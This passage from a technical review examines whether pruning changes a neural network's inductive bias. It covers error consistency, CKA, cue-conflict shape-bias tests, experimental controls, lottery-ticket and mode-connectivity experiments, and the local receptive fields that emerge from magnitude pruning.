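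Swapping the two networks in the 0.62 case gives 1.57, because KL divergence is not symmetric. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each network with the average of the two, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, for a single input. (Some papers report totals instead of averages. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, list Jensen-Shannon values in the hundreds for ImageNet, which can only be sums over many images.)

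With both divergences, a change in confidence can look like a change in preference. If pruning makes a network less certain about everything without changing how it ranks the classes, the divergence still rises. Goel and colleagues also note that neither divergence adjusts for accuracy.

### Error consistency

Error consistency measures whether two models make mistakes on the same inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters. For models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the agreement in correctness expected by chance is

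*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂),

and kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Suppose a dense network and the sparse network pruned from it each score 90%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 0.82. The observed agreement is 0.94, which gives a kappa of 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. Two dense networks with different seeds also score 90% each, but agree on only 90% of images, which gives 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. On 1,000 images, the counts are:

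| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | 810 | 10 | 180 | 0 |
| Two dense seeds | 850 | 50 | 100 | 0.44 |
| Sparse network and its parent | 870 | 70 | 60 | 0.67 |

Each network makes 100 mistakes. The sparse network repeats 70 of its parent's, while the reseeded dense network repeats 50. The reseeded network has the same architecture, data and training procedure as the parent, so the mistakes it doesn't share come from the random initial weights and data order. Pruning changed fewer of the parent's mistakes than reseeding did, so the sparse network counts as closer to the parent. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to interpret kappa. When accuracies are equal, a kappa of 0.67 is what we would get if the sparse network copied two thirds of its parent's results and produced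 the rest independently.

A high kappa still doesn't establish that pruning preserved the inductive bias, because the sparse network inherits its parent's weights and, with them, many accidental mistakes unrelated to any general preference. The 30 new mistakes may also have something in common. If pruning ten dense networks makes all ten misclassify the same 30 images, pruning has a systematic effect, even though each sparse network is closer to its parent than a reseeded one would be. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) looks for such images, on which pruned and unpruned models strongly disagree.

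Kappa is also noisy. On 1,000 images, a standard large-sample approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.59 to 0.75 for the sparse network and 0.35 to 0.54 for the reseeded one. On 100 images, the intervals are roughly 0.42 to 0.92 and 0.16 to 0.73, too wide to tell the two networks apart. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test results and recalculating kappa each time. When they applied it to well-known comparisons of vision models with people, many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant. These intervals reflect only the variation due to the choice of images, so an experimenter also needs several seeds to measure how much kappa varies between training runs.

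Kappa counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if their answers differ. The sparse network and its parent could give the same wrong answer on all or none of the 70 images they both get wrong, so their fractional disagreement could be anywhere from 6% to 13%, compared with 10% to 15% for the parent and the reseeded dense network. The sparse network could therefore have the higher kappa and still disagree with its parent more often than the reseeded network does. Goel and colleagues' alternative, CAPA, replaces observed agreement with the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each answer were sampled from that model's predicted probabilities. CAPA distinguishes between different mistakes and accounts for confidence, but a model that spreads its probability over several answers scores below 1 even when compared with itself.

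On ImageNet, kappa is high for almost any pair of standard networks. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained variants of ResNet-18 that differed in seed, optimizer, learning rate, architecture and other respects. Kappa was about 0.7 whatever they changed. In one comparison, all 13 networks got the same 48.2% of the 50,000 validation images right and the same 14.3% wrong, and they were split on the other 37.5%. When Meding and colleagues removed the images that every network got right or every network got wrong, kappa fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero.

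Some of that fall is unavoidable, because removing unanimous images removes only agreements. The comparison with a seed baseline is still useful. If every model gets the same 800 of the example's 1,000 images right and the same 40 wrong, then on the remaining 160, kappa is 0.20 between the sparse network and its parent and −0.33 between the two dense seeds, so the gap grows from 0.22 to 0.53.

Inputs unlike the training data can help for the same reason, although networks may agree on those too. Geirhos and colleagues measured average kappas of 0.48 to 0.67 between convolutional networks on three sets of altered images. They describe similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, always return the same sorted list by different methods. Kappa is undefined when neither model makes any errors, as with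 the colour and shape rules on blue cubes and red spheres.

### Similarity between layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the activity of two layers. The experimenter runs the same *m* inputs through both networks and, for each one, makes a table of how similar the layer's activity is for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables after centring. In the form given in *MIPIC* (2026), with tables *K* and *L*,

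CKA = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √(HSIC(*K*, *K*) · HSIC(*L*, *L*)), where HSIC(*K*, *L*) = tr(*KHLH*) / (*m* − 1)².

The matrix *H* subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. In the common linear version, *K* = *XX*ᵀ, where *X* holds the layer's activations. CKA is convenient for structured pruning because it compares the similarities between inputs in each layer, so the two layers don't need matching neurons or even the same width.

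The main problem with using linear CKA to compare pruned and dense networks is redundancy. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating a feature increases that feature's influence on linear CKA, and pruning often removes duplicates. For example, a dense layer might have nine identical units for colour and one for shape, where the two features are uncorrelated and vary equally. If pruning keeps one unit of each kind, the layer keeps all its information, but its CKA with the parent is 10/√(82 × 2), or 0.78. If pruning instead deletes the shape unit and keeps all nine colour units, the layer can no longer support a shape rule, but its CKA is higher, at 0.99.

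*Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* (2019) uses a method that would rank these two layers correctly. It pruned VGG-16, an image classifier trained to distinguish bird species, and then tried to reconstruct the dense network's features from the pruned network's features. The part it could not reconstruct measured the information that pruning had discarded. In the colour-and-shape example, one unit of each kind is enough to reconstruct all ten, whereas nine colour units can't reconstruct shape. But a network may retain information that it doesn't use, so reconstructing shape doesn't show that the network still classifies by it.

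CKA can also be high for unrelated layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the score expected by chance grows with the ratio of features to inputs. For two unrelated layers with 512 independent features each, a rough calculation gives a CKA of 0.50 on 512 inputs. If structured pruning halves the width of one layer, the score falls to about 0.41, which could be mistaken for a loss of similarity. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version, and also cites work in which researchers deliberately changed CKA by arbitrary amounts without changing what the network did. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise or shuffling the correspondence between inputs raised the ordinary CKA score but not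 the debiased one.

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works with any similarity measure. They shuffle the inputs for one network many times, recalculate the score each time, and treat a high percentile of the shuffled scores as zero. If a study reports the best match among many pairs of layers, they repeat that search in every shuffle, because the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. After this correction, much of the reported convergence between large models disappeared when measured with CKA, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained. Shuffling tests whether two layers are related at all, and a pruned layer almost certainly is related to its parent. A study still needs a seed baseline to test whether the pruned layer is closer to the parent than a reseeded layer is.

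If two networks behave differently, their internal activity must differ in some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with different internal activity can still behave alike, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* explains. A low CKA is therefore a reason to compare predictions, but is not by itself evidence that the inductive bias has changed.

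### Shape against texture

None of these measures identifies the preference that changed. Cue-conflict images test one particular preference by making two cues point to different answers. Geirhos and others introduced the best-known set in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used neural style transfer, a method that repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make images such as a boat with the texture of a chair. The set contains 1,280 images, and the network chooses among 16 broad categories. The score is

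shape bias = (shape answers) / (shape answers + texture answers).

Shape bias excludes images on which the network chooses neither cue, so the score can mislead when a network has lost accuracy. Suppose a dense network gives 210 shape answers and 490 texture answers on 1,000 images, for a shape bias of 30%. After pruning, it gives 200 of each, and the score rises to 50% even though the sparse network chooses shape slightly less often than the dense network did. The score rises because the network has become worse at recognizing textures, which can be seen only in the raw counts.

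The shape-bias score also depends heavily on how the images are made. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), a single ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4% on the original images, 66.3% after masking removed the texture outside the object's outline, and 89.1% when the masked object was shrunk to a quarter of its size. On the shrunken images, the network's classification matched either the shape or the texture only 42.7% of the time. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that shape bias rose in every model it tested as the background texture became less prominent.

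The "texture" in these images also carries colour and fragments of the original object's outline, according to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives further examples of shape leaking into the texture cue. A difference between a sparse and a dense network on identical images could still be informative, particularly if it persists across several versions of the images, but a single percentage is weak evidence of whether either network relies more on shape or texture.

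These studies examined dense networks. Cue-conflict tests and error-consistency studies that compare pruned networks with their dense parents seem to be rare or nonexistent, so it is still unclear whether pruning moves an image classifier towards shape or texture.

### Measuring the retrained architecture

Disagreement, divergence, kappa, CKA and cue-conflict scores all describe a trained function. They can answer the retraining question only if someone trains the mask again, several times and from new random weights, and then measures the resulting networks. (Linear mode connectivity, the absence of a rise in error along the straight line between two sets of weights, concerns the trained weights themselves, and prune potential, the share of weights a network can lose before its error rises appreciably, concerns its tolerance of pruning.)

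The kappa of 0.67 between the sparse network and its parent may depend on inherited weights, so it is not evidence about retraining. If sparse networks trained from fresh weights have an average kappa of 0.44 with the dense networks, the same as the dense networks have with each other, the test has detected no effect of the mask. If the average is 0.30 at equal accuracy, the interpretation depends on how much the sparse networks agree with each other. If their average kappa with each other is also only 0.30, the mask may have made training less predictable. If it is 0.44 or more, the mask has probably shifted them towards a different bias that they share.

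Training a masked network on other data tests whether the mask encodes something useful beyond the original task. The experimenter finds a mask on one dataset, trains the surviving connections on a second dataset from new or rewound weights, and compares the result with a dense network and a randomly masked one. Evci and colleagues cite two studies in which winning tickets found on large datasets worked on smaller ones, but not the reverse. They attribute this to ordinary transfer learning, because their own experiments indicate that a ticket largely relearns the solution found by the pruned network it came from.

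If that is right, much of the apparent transfer may come from the early weights, so the experiment should include a version with new random weights. Accuracy on the second dataset shows which solution training tends to find there only if the data support two rules equally well and a later test separates them.

### Controls

Using a dense network retrained from a different seed as a baseline prevents both overestimating and underestimating how much pruning changed a network's behaviour. A kappa of 0.7 between a sparse network and its parent on ImageNet does not prove that pruning preserved the parent's behaviour, because Meding and colleagues got about the same value after changing the architecture. Nor is a disagreement of 10% evidence of damage if the reseeded dense network disagrees with the parent just as often.

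A random mask of equal sparsity helps separate the effect of the pruning method from effects that any loss of connections would produce. *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (Paganini and Forde, 2020) reports that several ways of removing the smallest channels from LeNet, a small digit classifier, gave only marginally better accuracy than removing channels at random. The random mask should also keep the same number of weights in each layer as the pruning mask. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from how sparsity is spread across the layers rather than from which connections were removed.

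Sparsity also reduces the number of parameters. Training a small dense network with the same number of parameters helps separate this effect from that of the pattern of missing weights. If the small dense network shows the same change in preference as the sparse one, the pattern is probably not the cause. Evci and colleagues trained such a network alongside their 80% sparse ResNet-50. It reached 71.95% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly better than the roughly 70.6% of sparse networks trained from scratch. With VGG-16, the small dense network did worse than the sparse one with suitable initial weights, reaching 61.75% compared with 62.71%.

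If a sparse network's new random weights have the wrong scale, its mask can look incapable of learning. The usual formula bases this scale on the number of connections each neuron would have in the dense network, which makes the signal too weak once most of them are removed. Evci and colleagues based it on each neuron's remaining connections instead. For a 95% sparse LeNet trained on digits, this raised average accuracy from 63.0%, with enormous variation between runs, to 97.7%. The change made no difference to ResNet-50, which has other components that keep the signal stable.

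Comparing networks at equal accuracy keeps a general decline in accuracy from being mistaken for a change of preference. If the parent scores 90% and the sparse network 80%, kappa can't exceed 0.62, even if the sparse network repeats every one of its parent's mistakes. That is lower than the 0.67 for the sparse network that matched its parent's accuracy, which repeated only 70 of the parent's 100 mistakes. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) finds that differences in accuracy also explain part of the low error consistency reported between people and image classifiers. The simplest solution is to compare networks at a sparsity where accuracy hasn't yet fallen. Stopping the dense network's training early would also equalize accuracy, but it would change the amount of training.

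A fair comparison should control for the amount of training, because pruned networks usually get more of it than the dense networks they came from. If a network trains for 90 epochs, loses most of its weights and trains for 60 more, it should be compared with a dense network that also trains for the extra 60, with the same step sizes. Otherwise an effect of longer training, such as learning more of the high-frequency patterns, may look like an effect of pruning. Paganini and Forde gave fine-tuned and rewound versions of LeNet the same amount of training. The two reached similar accuracy, but their masks were very different. Unequal training could not explain that difference, and comparing only accuracy would have missed it.

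## Training experiments on whether pruned networks return to the same solution

Researchers most often use lottery tickets to study whether pruned networks return to the same solution, because a ticket is retrained from early weights with a fixed mask. They can vary the mask and the starting weights separately, then check whether training ends at the trained solution used to create the mask.

### The original experiment and its control

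Frankle and Carbin applied iterative magnitude pruning to a fully connected network of about 266,000 weights, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights in each layer (10% in the output layer) and reset the rest to their initial values. They repeated the whole procedure five times. As a control, they kept each pruned network's mask but gave it new random starting weights, three times per network.

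With 21% of the weights left, the tickets reached their lowest validation loss (the error on held-out data, used to decide when to stop training) 38% sooner than the dense network. With 13.5% left, their accuracy was 0.3 percentage points higher than the dense network's. Their accuracy fell below the dense network's only when 2.9% of the weights (about 7,700) remained, compared with 21.1% (about 56,000) when training began from new random weights.

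The mask alone therefore doesn't explain a ticket's success, since the same connections gave worse results from different starting values. With 21% of the weights left, the tickets and the reinitialized networks all eventually classified every training example correctly, but the tickets were half a percentage point more accurate on test data at the lowest validation loss. The starting weights thus affected which of the well-fitting solutions training found, but the accuracy gap doesn't show how those solutions differed.

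In control experiments on two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, moderately pruned networks with reinitialized weights matched or exceeded the dense network's accuracy. Frankle and Carbin take this as a sign that the mask's pattern of connections may help by itself.

The experiment didn't work on larger networks. Frankle and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 in one shot and reset the remaining weights to their initial values. The pruned network reached 73.7% on ImageNet, 2.4 points below the dense network. The same mask with new random weights reached 73.4%, and a random mask reached 73.1%. On CIFAR-10, pruned VGG-16 reached 91.0% with new random weights and 90.9% with the original ones. In both cases, the original initial weights gave the pruned network little or no advantage. Rewinding the weights to their values several epochs into training solved the problem. To explain why,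 Frankle and colleagues examined whether training from a given point keeps arriving at the same solution.

### Linear mode connectivity

If two trained networks have the same architecture, an experimenter can mix their weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂, in any proportion α between 0 and 1. These mixtures form a straight line between the two networks. Writing *E* for the test error, the error barrier is

*B*(*W*₁, *W*₂) = max over α of *E*(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂) − ½[*E*(*W*₁) + *E*(*W*₂)].

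If the networks have errors of 24% and 26%, and the worst mixture has an error of 31%, the barrier is 6 points. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues checked 30 mixtures per pair and counted a pair as connected if its barrier was below 2 points.

To test whether a network's early weights determine where training ends, they copied a network partway through training, trained both copies to the end with different data orders, and measured the barrier between them. When they made the copies at initialization, every dense network except the small digit classifier failed the test, and mixtures of the trained copies did no better than random guessing. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 became stable about 3% of the way through training, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet at epoch 18, about 20% of the way through.

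The pruned networks became stable sooner than the dense ones. ResNet-50 with a mask from magnitude pruning was stable from epoch 5, so retraining it with a new data order from a point between epochs 5 and 18 led back to the same region, whereas retraining the dense network did not. At the highest sparsities tested, networks with magnitude-pruning masks matched the dense network's accuracy only when they were stable. Networks with random masks, or with new random weights, were never stable at those sparsities, except on the digit task. A mask from magnitude pruning can therefore make the outcome of training more predictable, but that outcome may still differ from the dense parent's solution.

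The absence of a barrier is weak evidence of a shared inductive bias. For example, a linear model could predict whether a block is stable from its colour (+1 for blue, −1 for red) and its shape (+1 for a cube, −1 for a sphere), answering "stable" when the weighted sum is positive. Weights of (1, 0) use only colour, and weights of (0, 1) use only shape. Every weighted average of the two classifies blue cubes and red spheres correctly, so the barrier is zero on data containing only those blocks. But the colour rule predicts that a blue sphere is stable, while the shape rule predicts that it is unstable.

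A barrier can also appear between networks that compute the same function. One way to compute |*x*| is max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), which uses two neurons with input weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Halfway between these two versions, both weights are zero, so the output is always zero. Testing whether two networks have learned the same solution therefore also requires comparing their predictions.

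### How closely tickets match the pruned solution

Evci and colleagues measured barriers and predictions for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained a dense network, gradually removing weights until it was 80% sparse, and called the result the pruned solution. They then applied its mask to the dense network's weights from about epoch 6 of roughly 100 and trained five tickets with different seeds. For comparison, they trained five networks with the same mask from random weights, and pruned other networks from different random initializations, each with its own mask.

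The tickets ended much closer to the pruned solution than the networks trained from random weights. Their average L2 distance from it was 39, compared with 216. There was no barrier between the tickets and the pruned solution, but there was a clear one for the networks trained from random weights. The predictions also differed:

| Sparse networks | Average accuracy | Disagreement with the pruned solution | Disagreement with each other | Accuracy of five combined |
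|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 75.73% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 76.27% |
| Same mask, random weights | 71.16% | 20.3% | 20.4% | 74.05% |
| Independently pruned | 75.65% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 77.80% |

The last column is the accuracy of an ensemble, which combines the predictions of five networks. An ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes. Combining five tickets added only 0.54 points to their average accuracy, compared with 2.15 for independently pruned networks and 2.89 for networks trained from random weights.

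The independently pruned networks provide a baseline for how much predictions differ when both training and pruning are repeated with a different seed. The tickets agreed with the pruned solution more often than these networks did, so they reproduced some features of that solution that not every good sparse ResNet-50 shares. Even so, the tickets disagreed with it on almost one image in ten (9.4%).

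Some of that disagreement probably comes from retraining itself. In a parallel experiment with a 95% sparse digit classifier, Evci and colleagues restarted training from the finished pruned weights with new data orders. The restarted networks disagreed with the pruned solution on 0.77% of test images, the tickets on 0.89%, and networks trained from random weights on 2.8%. Rewinding to initialization therefore changed the predictions only slightly more than restarting from the finished weights. Evci and colleagues did not report this control for ResNet-50.

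The networks trained from random weights are 4.4 points less accurate than the pruned solution, so some disagreement with it is unavoidable. A rough way to adjust for this is to rescale each pair's disagreement to the range that their error rates allow, which gives 0.19 for the tickets and 0.33 for both the networks trained from random weights and the independently pruned networks. By this measure, networks that shared the pruned solution's mask but not its early weights were no closer to it than networks pruned from a different dense network.

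All these comparisons are with the pruned solution, not the dense parent. If pruning had already shifted a preference, a ticket that relearned the pruned solution would probably reproduce the shift. The figures also do not establish how far the tickets are from the parent. If the pruned solution disagreed with its dense parent on 10% of images, a ticket that disagreed with the pruned solution on 9.4% could disagree with the parent on anything from 0.6% to 19.4%.

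### Small changes over many rounds of pruning

In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) followed networks from one round of iterative magnitude pruning to the next. In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and from two smaller networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They counted a barrier as small only if it was below the normal variation in error between training runs.

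When Paul and colleagues rewound the weights to a late enough point in training, successive networks that matched the dense parent's accuracy had no barrier between them after the first round or so of pruning. Once the networks became too sparse to match that accuracy, they were no longer connected to each other. The researchers conclude that a useful mask picks out a smaller set of weights that still contains a good solution connected to the current one.

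Training also has to reach that solution from the rewound weights. To test this, they moved the rewound weights in a random direction, as far as the next mask would move them, and trained again. At the sparsities where pruning succeeded, training still returned to the same region. The rewound weights were therefore robust to a change of that size, whether from the mask or in a random direction.

They also derived an approximate limit on how many weights one round can remove. Near a solution, they treated the region of low error as an ellipsoid with radius *r*ᵢ in direction *i*. Removing weights moves the network a distance *R* from the solution. If the network currently has *D* weights, and the weights left after pruning behave like a random selection of directions, they can very probably still reach the region when the fraction removed, *f*, satisfies

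*f* < (1/*D*) · Σᵢ *r*ᵢ² / (*R*² + *r*ᵢ²).

If every radius equals *R*, the formula allows half the weights to be removed. If the error rises four times as steeply in every direction, each radius halves and the limit falls to a fifth of the weights. *R* also grows as more weights are removed, which lowers the limit further. In the experiments, the region became narrower as sparsity increased, so later rounds could remove a smaller fraction. The formula predicted the limit for random removal well. Magnitude pruning could sometimes slightly exceed the limit, because small weights tend to lie in directions where the error changes slowly. These results suggest that heavy one-shot pruning is more likely than gradual pruning to force retraining into a different region.

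The exception was the first step, from the dense network to one with 80% of its weights, where Paul and colleagues found a small barrier on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. Pruning may not be the cause, because the dense network was not yet stable at their rewind point. Two dense runs from the same weights would also end with a barrier between them. Moving the dense weights randomly by the same distance as the first mask produced a much larger barrier than the mask did.

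On ImageNet there was also a barrier between the earliest and the sparsest matching networks, even though each network in the series was connected to the next.

An inductive bias may shift in the same way, through small changes that each leave most of it intact. This is an inference, because Paul and colleagues measured the error along the paths, not the networks' predictions on particular images. Suppose, for example, that ten rounds of pruning and retraining move the model with colour and shape weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in equal steps. Its accuracy on blue cubes and red spheres never falls, and each network is close to the one before it. But its score for a blue sphere drops by 0.2 a round, from 1 to −1, so the model starts with the colour rule and ends with the shape rule. In a real network, if each of ten rounds changed the answers on 3% of images, the last network could differ from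 the first on up to 30%, or on far fewer if later rounds reversed earlier changes.

The barrier on ImageNet is consistent with this kind of drift but does not establish it, because networks that compute the same function can also have a barrier between them. A direct test would compare the network from each round with the dense parent on images where two rules give different answers.

### Signs as carriers of the solution

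Gadhikar and colleagues found that learned signs restore the accuracy of a retrained mask. Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find a Winning Sign*, tested whether signs also bring training back to the same solution. They took networks pruned by repeated learning-rate rewinding, kept the mask and the sign of every surviving weight, randomized the magnitudes and trained again.

On CIFAR-100 this did no better than using the mask alone, and the retrained networks had a large barrier to the pruned solution. The problem was in the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and have a few parameters of their own. The experiment had reset these too. When Oh and colleagues kept the normalization parameters at their trained values and randomized only the other magnitudes, accuracy was comparable to the pruned network's. The barrier was low even though only about 9% of the weights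 remained. (Gadhikar and colleagues used masks from other pruning methods and may have treated normalization differently.)

Oh and colleagues then changed the pruning procedure so that the normalization parameters could also start afresh. Each time the network processes a batch of data during pruning, it uses

ψ_used = α·ψ_current + (1 − α)·ψ_initial,

where ψ stands for the normalization parameters and α is a new random number between 0 and 1. The network therefore has to work with normalization anywhere between its initial and current settings. After pruning, the experimenters transferred only the mask and the signs to a new random network and trained it normally.

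A ResNet-50 trained this way with 27% of its weights reached 74.65% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.48% for the pruned network that supplied the signs and 75.26% for the dense network. Signs from ordinary learning-rate rewinding gave 73.20%. With 14% of the weights, the new method reached 73.65%, which is 1.61 percentage points below the dense network. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the barriers between the retrained networks and the pruned solution were low.

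The results suggest that the mask and signs are enough for training to return to roughly the same region, provided the pruning procedure prepares the network for it. But Oh and colleagues tested connectivity with the sparse solution, not the dense parent, and did not compare predictions on individual images. It is therefore still unknown whether the signs also preserve a preference such as shape over colour.

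To find out what the connections alone lead a network to learn, an experimenter has to randomize the signs of the weights as well as their magnitudes. Signs kept from a trained network carry over some of what it learned.

### Transfer to other datasets

If a ticket found on one dataset also trains well on another, its mask might contain a generally useful preference, such as for local patterns in images. Frankle and colleagues cite experiments by Morcos and others (2019) in which tickets transferred between image datasets. But a ticket is usually transferred with its early weights, which in large networks have already had some training on the first dataset. In Frankle and colleagues' own experiments, for example, ResNet-50 tickets needed about five epochs of training on ImageNet before rewinding worked.

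This fits Evci and colleagues' view that ticket transfer is ordinary transfer learning. They point out that tickets transfer only from large datasets to small ones, but the mask could also produce this asymmetry, because pruning on a small dataset might remove connections the network needs for a larger one.

A transfer experiment needs two controls besides the mask with entirely random weights to separate these explanations. The first is the dense network with the ticket's early weights. If it benefits as much as the ticket, the early weights explain the transfer. The second is the mask with learned signs and random magnitudes, which tests whether the signs produce the benefit. Oh and colleagues leave transfer with learned signs to future work.

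### Tickets and ordinary training

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that dense training works by finding and training a well-initialized subnetwork, and that dense networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. If this is right, studying these subnetworks would help explain the inductive bias of dense networks too. They described the conjecture as untested.

Later results give the conjecture little support. In large networks, tickets reset to initialization did hardly better than random masks, so the experiments did not find the well-initialized subnetworks that the conjecture requires. Evci and colleagues explain successful tickets more simply, as relearning the pruned solution, which doesn't require the dense network to have trained that subnetwork in particular. Schoots and colleagues found that wider networks spread their solutions over more weights, which also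 counts against a strong version of the conjecture, although a ticket could still be hidden among those weights.

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) accept that tickets exist but object more broadly that they are an edge case with little relevance to practice. Finding a ticket requires training the dense network first, the procedure is sensitive to training settings, and sparsity may not speed up training on modern hardware. They quote Jonathan Frankle himself as saying in 2023, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets". They think research on tickets is valuable when it improves general theories of training, but that explaining tickets for their own sake achieves little.

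This objection is mainly about usefulness, and Jeffares and van der Schaar do not test whether dense training works through tickets. Even if tickets explain nothing about dense networks, they can still show what happens when someone retrains a mask. But the objection limits how far the results apply to pruned networks in use. An engineer who fine-tunes a pruned model, or deploys it without retraining, never rewinds it, so these experiments do not show how much of the dense parent's behaviour that model keeps.

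## Inspection of the connections and computation that pruning leaves

Lottery-ticket experiments test whether training returns to a known solution, but they don't show what kind of solution it is. Researchers can find out by inspecting the pattern of connections that survive pruning, or what those connections compute.

### Local patches in a fully connected network

The architecture of a fully connected network does not specify which pixels are neighbours. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, a fully connected network starting from random weights would learn the shuffled images just as well on average. A convolutional network would probably do much worse, because its filters rely on nearby pixels being related. So if pruning a fully connected network leaves a spatial pattern, the pattern must come from the training data and the pruning.

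Franco Pellegrini and Giulio Biroli looked for such a pattern in *Sifting out the features by pruning*. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on ImageNet32, which contains nearly 1.3 million ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 input values across three colour channels. They added no shifted or mirrored copies, which would have favoured features that work anywhere in the picture. They then used iterative magnitude pruning, each round removing 30% of the remaining weights in each hidden layer and rewinding the rest to the values they had after 1,000 training steps.

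Validation accuracy rose from under 9% to over 12% with 99% of the weights removed, so the sparse network generalized better to new images of the same kind than the dense network it was pruned from. An accuracy of 12% is low for ImageNet, but guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

The surviving weights were unevenly distributed. With 1% of the weights left, a first-layer unit keeps about 31 of its 3,072 inputs on average, but a small group of units kept far more. Random pruning would leave most units close to the average. Deleting the highly connected units from the finished network reduced accuracy much faster than deleting the least connected ones.

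To measure whether a unit's inputs were close together, Pellegrini and Biroli took every pair of pixels connected to the same unit and recorded the displacement **d** from one to the other. They then counted how often each displacement occurred:

*S*(**d**) = Σⱼ Σ *m*ᵢⱼ · *m*ᵢ′ⱼ,

where the inner sum runs over all pairs of inputs *i* and *i*′ separated by **d**, and *m*ᵢⱼ is 1 if input *i* is still connected to unit *j* and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit keeps three pixels in a row, at (5, 5), (6, 5) and (7, 5). The displacements (1, 0) and (−1, 0) each occur twice, and (2, 0) and (−2, 0) once. If the three pixels were scattered across the image, the unit would add only to the counts for long displacements.

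Short displacements are more common than long ones even in a dense layer, because a 32-by-32 image has 992 pairs of pixels one step apart horizontally but only 32 pairs 31 steps apart. The count is therefore informative only when compared with the counts for dense and randomly pruned layers. Pellegrini and Biroli report that those layers looked very different from the layers pruned by magnitude.

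After magnitude pruning, the surviving inputs clustered in small patches, both within a colour channel and across channels, and the clusters tightened as pruning continued. Many of the best-connected units had adjacent bands of positive and negative weights, which make them respond to edges, much as convolutional filters do. Similar filters appeared at several positions, and second-layer units also took input from fairly local regions. The pruned network only partly resembles a convolutional one, because each position still has its own weights and the least connected units showed no locality.

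A local mask is an inductive bias that remains when the network is retrained from new random weights. Each first-layer unit can combine only the pixels in its patch, so the masked network should no longer learn shuffled images as easily as ordinary ones. Pellegrini and Biroli did not report testing this. They trained the masked networks from weights saved early in training, so the rise in accuracy may not be due to the mask alone.

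### Dependence on data and labels

When Pellegrini and Biroli repeated the procedure with less data, down to 2% of the images, the benefit of pruning shrank and then disappeared. The masks also lost their locality, and the number of connections per unit matched what random pruning would produce. Pellegrini and Biroli suggest that with few examples, random fluctuations in the weights become as large as the differences that reflect useful features, so ranking weights by size mostly selects noise.

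They also relabeled the same images in two ways. One merged the 1,000 classes into ten meaningful groups, such as dogs or devices. The other grouped the classes by the last digit of their class number, which is arbitrary. Accuracy reached 36% with the meaningful groups and at most 13% with the arbitrary ones, where guessing would give 10%. Pruning improved accuracy and produced local masks only with the meaningful groups.

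Photographs have the same local structure whatever their labels, so local masks must also depend on the network learning something general from that structure. Magnitude pruning therefore seems to strengthen a preference for local patterns that training has already begun to build into the weights, rather than add a fixed preference of its own. If the network has mostly memorized the training examples, there is little such preference to strengthen.

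### Why the surviving inputs are neighbours

Magnitude pruning doesn't use the positions of pixels, so it is not obvious why it should keep connections to neighbouring ones. *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (Redman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation based on edges. Sharp edges in photographs create relationships among three or more pixels that pairwise correlations can't capture. Pixel values that followed a Gaussian distribution would have no such relationships, because their averages and pairwise correlations would describe them completely.

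These non-Gaussian relationships also carry most of the local information. Redman and colleagues used two standard methods to break images into components. Principal component analysis, which uses only pairwise correlations, gave wave patterns that spread across the whole image. Independent component analysis, which finds the most non-Gaussian components, gave mostly local ones.

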